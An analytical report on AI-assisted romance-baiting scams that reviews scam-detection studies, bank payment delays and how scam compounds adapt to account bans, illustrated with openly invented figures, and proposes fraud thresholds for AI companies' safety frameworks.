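Protections that act before a conversation starts are less effective against scams that turn dangerous partway through, according to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*. Newer systems therefore follow the whole exchange. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) tests one that keeps a running summary of the chat. The system flagged all 83 real romance-fraud chats in a public collection, typically by the sixth message of several hundred. Its single-message check alone caught only about 7% of the chats.

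That is a large improvement on the filters, but the collection contains no harmless chats, so a program that flagged every stranger would also have caught all 83. On a second, mixed set, the system caught 126 of 128 scams and wrongly flagged 4 of 150 ordinary conversations (2.7%). Adnan and colleagues then wrote 76 harmless chats that begin like scams, and the system flagged 5 of them (6.6%). Two of those five were among the ten chats that began with a "wrong number" message, the usual opening in romance-baiting.

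Even a low false-alarm rate can make most warnings false. If 1% of 10,000 chats with new contacts are scams, a system that catches 98% of scams flags 98 of the 100. At a false-alarm rate of 6.6%, it also flags about 650 harmless chats, so only 13% of its warnings are right. People who learn this may start to ignore the warnings.

Predicting when a scam will reach the payment is also harder than recognizing the scam. In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 11,573 conversations from victims' reports and had models predict after each turn whether the scammer was about to ask for money or information. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, four general-purpose models scored 63 to 70. A formula based only on the number of turns so far scored 78, and the best classifier trained on the data scored 83. When all methods were set to the same false-alarm rate, the first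 alert came only one or two turns before the request. These conversations are much shorter than a real courtship, so the lead time could differ in a long scam.

A model can also recognize danger without acting on it. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had five models advise the target in simulated housing scams. None explicitly endorsed an unsafe step, but they told the target to check, be careful or stop in anywhere from 0% to 96.3% of scams.

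The value of a warning depends on whether the victim believes it. In *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, Tan, See and Kok (2025) asked 78 people to judge eight conversations, half of them scams. Those who saw a risk score and a prediction of the scammer's next message were right 95.2% of the time, against 89.6% for the rest. The gain was clear for job scams but not for love or investment scams, which nearly everyone recognized without help. The warnings were unrealistically good, because the researchers set the scores from the right answers and based the predictions on what the scammer said next. Kim and colleagues found that their system raised users' suspicion and kept it high in simulated phone scams. In both studies, people were judging scams they had lost nothing to, whereas someone who has exchanged messages with a persona for six weeks may want the warning to be wrong.

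Meta (2026) is testing Scam Alert, an optional WhatsApp feature that checks messages from people outside the user's contacts. The check runs on the phone, so the messages stay private. A user who disagrees with a warning can mark the chat as trusted, and the feature won't flag it again. This is reasonable for false alarms, but a victim who already trusts the persona could also turn off the protection this way. Meta will receive anonymous totals of warnings and user responses, which will show how often people accept a warning but not whether they later lose money.

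### Delaying the payment

A bank can still intervene after a scammer has won the victim's trust, when the victim tries to pay. Banks often call customers about suspicious payments, and Ma and colleagues built a system that identifies the type of scam from the customer's answers. In 1,115 customer-service conversations, it chose the correct type from six broad categories up to 84% of the time. This could help staff ask better questions, but the test didn't measure how many customers kept their money.

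Customers may insist on paying even when bank staff try to talk them out of it, as in cases cited by Tan and colleagues. A delay doesn't need the customer's agreement, though the scammer can use the time to coach the victim or suggest another bank. A bank could estimate the effect of delays by comparing customers whose payments were just large enough to trigger one with those whose payments fell just short. It would need to track both groups' total losses for several months, including those through other banks, and weigh any reduction against the delays to legitimate payments.

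### How gangs adapt

Suppose an AI company bans every account belonging to the invented compound, which has 750 specialist places and takes $6.0m a year. If the compound did not respond, losses would return to the $2.0m baseline. The other rows use invented figures for three possible responses.

| Response to the ban | Change in the model | Losses | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Contacts and trust-building return to baseline | $2.0m | $4.0m |
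| Moves to an open-weight model | Trust-building is 1.4 times the baseline instead of 1.5; contacts stay doubled | $5.6m | $0.4m |
| Brings in more workers | Contacts stay doubled; trust-building returns to baseline | $4.0m | $2.0m |
| Moves idle staff to another scam | Romance-baiting returns to baseline; the new scam takes $1.5m | $3.5m | $2.5m |

If the chances of these responses are 10%, 50%, 20% and 20%, the ban prevents an average of $1.5m, well under half the figure in the first row. The estimate also depends on how quickly the gang adapts. If the compound needs two months to get an open-weight model working, the ban prevents $1.0m in the first year instead of $0.4m. Repeated bans could therefore be worthwhile even against a gang that always comes back, if each restart takes time.

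Changing the type of scam may be a criminal operation's easiest response to an intervention. The network OpenAI banned was already running investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams, and some of its members combined them. An analyst who tracked only romance-baiting would count money that moved to fake fines as harm prevented. The records used to check whether an intervention worked should cover every fraud the same staff could run.

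Adding senior staff addresses a different problem. If the compound has only 300 specialist places and bank delays halve the share of victims who pay, losses fall from $2.4m to $1.2m, but another 450 people who are ready for handover still don't reach a specialist. If the gang expands its team to reach them all, losses rise to $3.0m, more than before the delays. Without evidence that the delays caused the expansion, they shouldn't be blamed for the increase, because they halve what the gang earns from each extra victim and so make expansion less attractive. If the gang would have expanded anyway, losses without the delays would have been $6.0m, so the delays prevent $3.0m.

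### Harm to the people in the compounds

Victims' losses don't include what happens to the workers, many of whom are captives. In the table above, a ban prevents $2.0m of losses when the compound responds by bringing in more workers, but the compound then needs twice as many people to hold the conversations. If it traffics them, the ban protects some people's savings but leads to others being held captive.

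Automation could instead reduce trafficking, since a gang would need fewer new chat workers. The workers it already holds may not benefit, because the gang might demand ransoms from their families or force them into other work rather than release them. Gressel and colleagues note that automation doesn't immediately end the reliance on coerced labour, and thousands of people remain trapped. Some of the Cambodian network's conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts, though OpenAI couldn't establish any individual's circumstances.

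An analyst should estimate how many people are held captive and for how long, as well as how much money victims lose. Combining these into one figure would require putting a price on a month of someone's freedom, and the price chosen could determine the result. Keeping the estimates separate also shows when one intervention needs to be paired with another. Gressel and colleagues recommend legal immunity and help with reintegration for people whom gangs forced to commit crimes. A model of victims' losses would include neither, but both could make it easier for workers to leave and give evidence.

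### Fraud in the companies' safety frameworks

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, which define the capabilities that would make a model too dangerous without extra protection. Jackson and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds in the versions published by January 2026. The thresholds from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't mention fraud. OpenAI's and Anthropic's concern hacking, such as finding unknown software flaws, while Google DeepMind's refer more broadly to high-impact cyberattacks. Meta's framework includes "scaled long form fraud and scams", with romance-baiting as its example.

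The comparison covers only the cyber thresholds in the companies' frameworks, and companies revise these frameworks, so we can't tell from it how they treat fraud in late 2026. A company can also act on fraud outside its framework. For example, OpenAI bans scam networks, and Anthropic says it tests new models on simulated romance scams.

Because Meta's threshold requires a model to automate the whole scam, a hybrid operation could do a great deal of harm without reaching it. In the hypothetical compound with 750 places, AI triples the losses while people still handle every extraction. A company could detect this earlier with a threshold for a single stage. For trust-building, the threshold might be that trained workers using the model produce twice as many handovers per hour as workers using the tools of January 2024. To apply it, the company would need an agreed event that marks the handover,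 a trial that includes people working with AI, and a rule for inconclusive results. It would also have to decide in advance what to do if a model crosses the threshold.

The case for such a threshold is that gangs already work this way, and that full automation may come too late to serve as a warning. Measuring from a fixed baseline date would also reveal a gradual rise in what AI adds over several models.

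One argument against the threshold is that a model could cross it and add almost no harm if a shortage of specialists still limits what the compound can do. The capability is also hard to withhold because ordinary users want warm, fluent conversation in many languages, and one company's restraint achieves little if an open-weight model converses just as well. Finally, frameworks are meant for severe risks, and each scam ruins only one household, although the FBI's figure of $7.2bn in losses to crypto investment fraud in 2025 suggests that the total is severe enough.

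These are good reasons not to block a release because of one stage, but weaker reasons not to use the threshold to trigger closer monitoring, such as a search for accounts that conduct dozens of similar courtships, or an early warning to banks and messaging companies.

### What a report should state

Anyone using an estimate to choose a measure needs to know which parts came from trials, which from experts and which from assumptions. The main entries for the invented compound, where every figure is an assumption, would look like this.

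| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Coverage | One compound, all its victims, one year |
| Baseline | The tools it used in January 2026, without the new chatbot, and six months to recruit |
| Stage rates | 1% of contacts pass screening; 2.5% of those reach the handover without AI and 3.75% with it; 40% of those pay |
| Uncertainty in the rates | AI multiplies contacts by 1 to 4 and trust-building success by 1 to 2.5 |
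| Limiting stage | Extraction, with 300 places; even odds that it grows to 750 |
| Harm added by AI | $0 to $4.0m a year; about $0.4m with 300 places, or $3.1m on average with 750 |
| Workers | Number in captivity with and without AI: unknown |
| Adaptation | After a ban, an open-weight model within two months |
| Date | December 2026; repeat when a better open-weight model appears |
| Evidence that would change it | Records of victims waiting for a specialist; a trial of trained workers with and without the chatbot; losses that don't fall after a ban |
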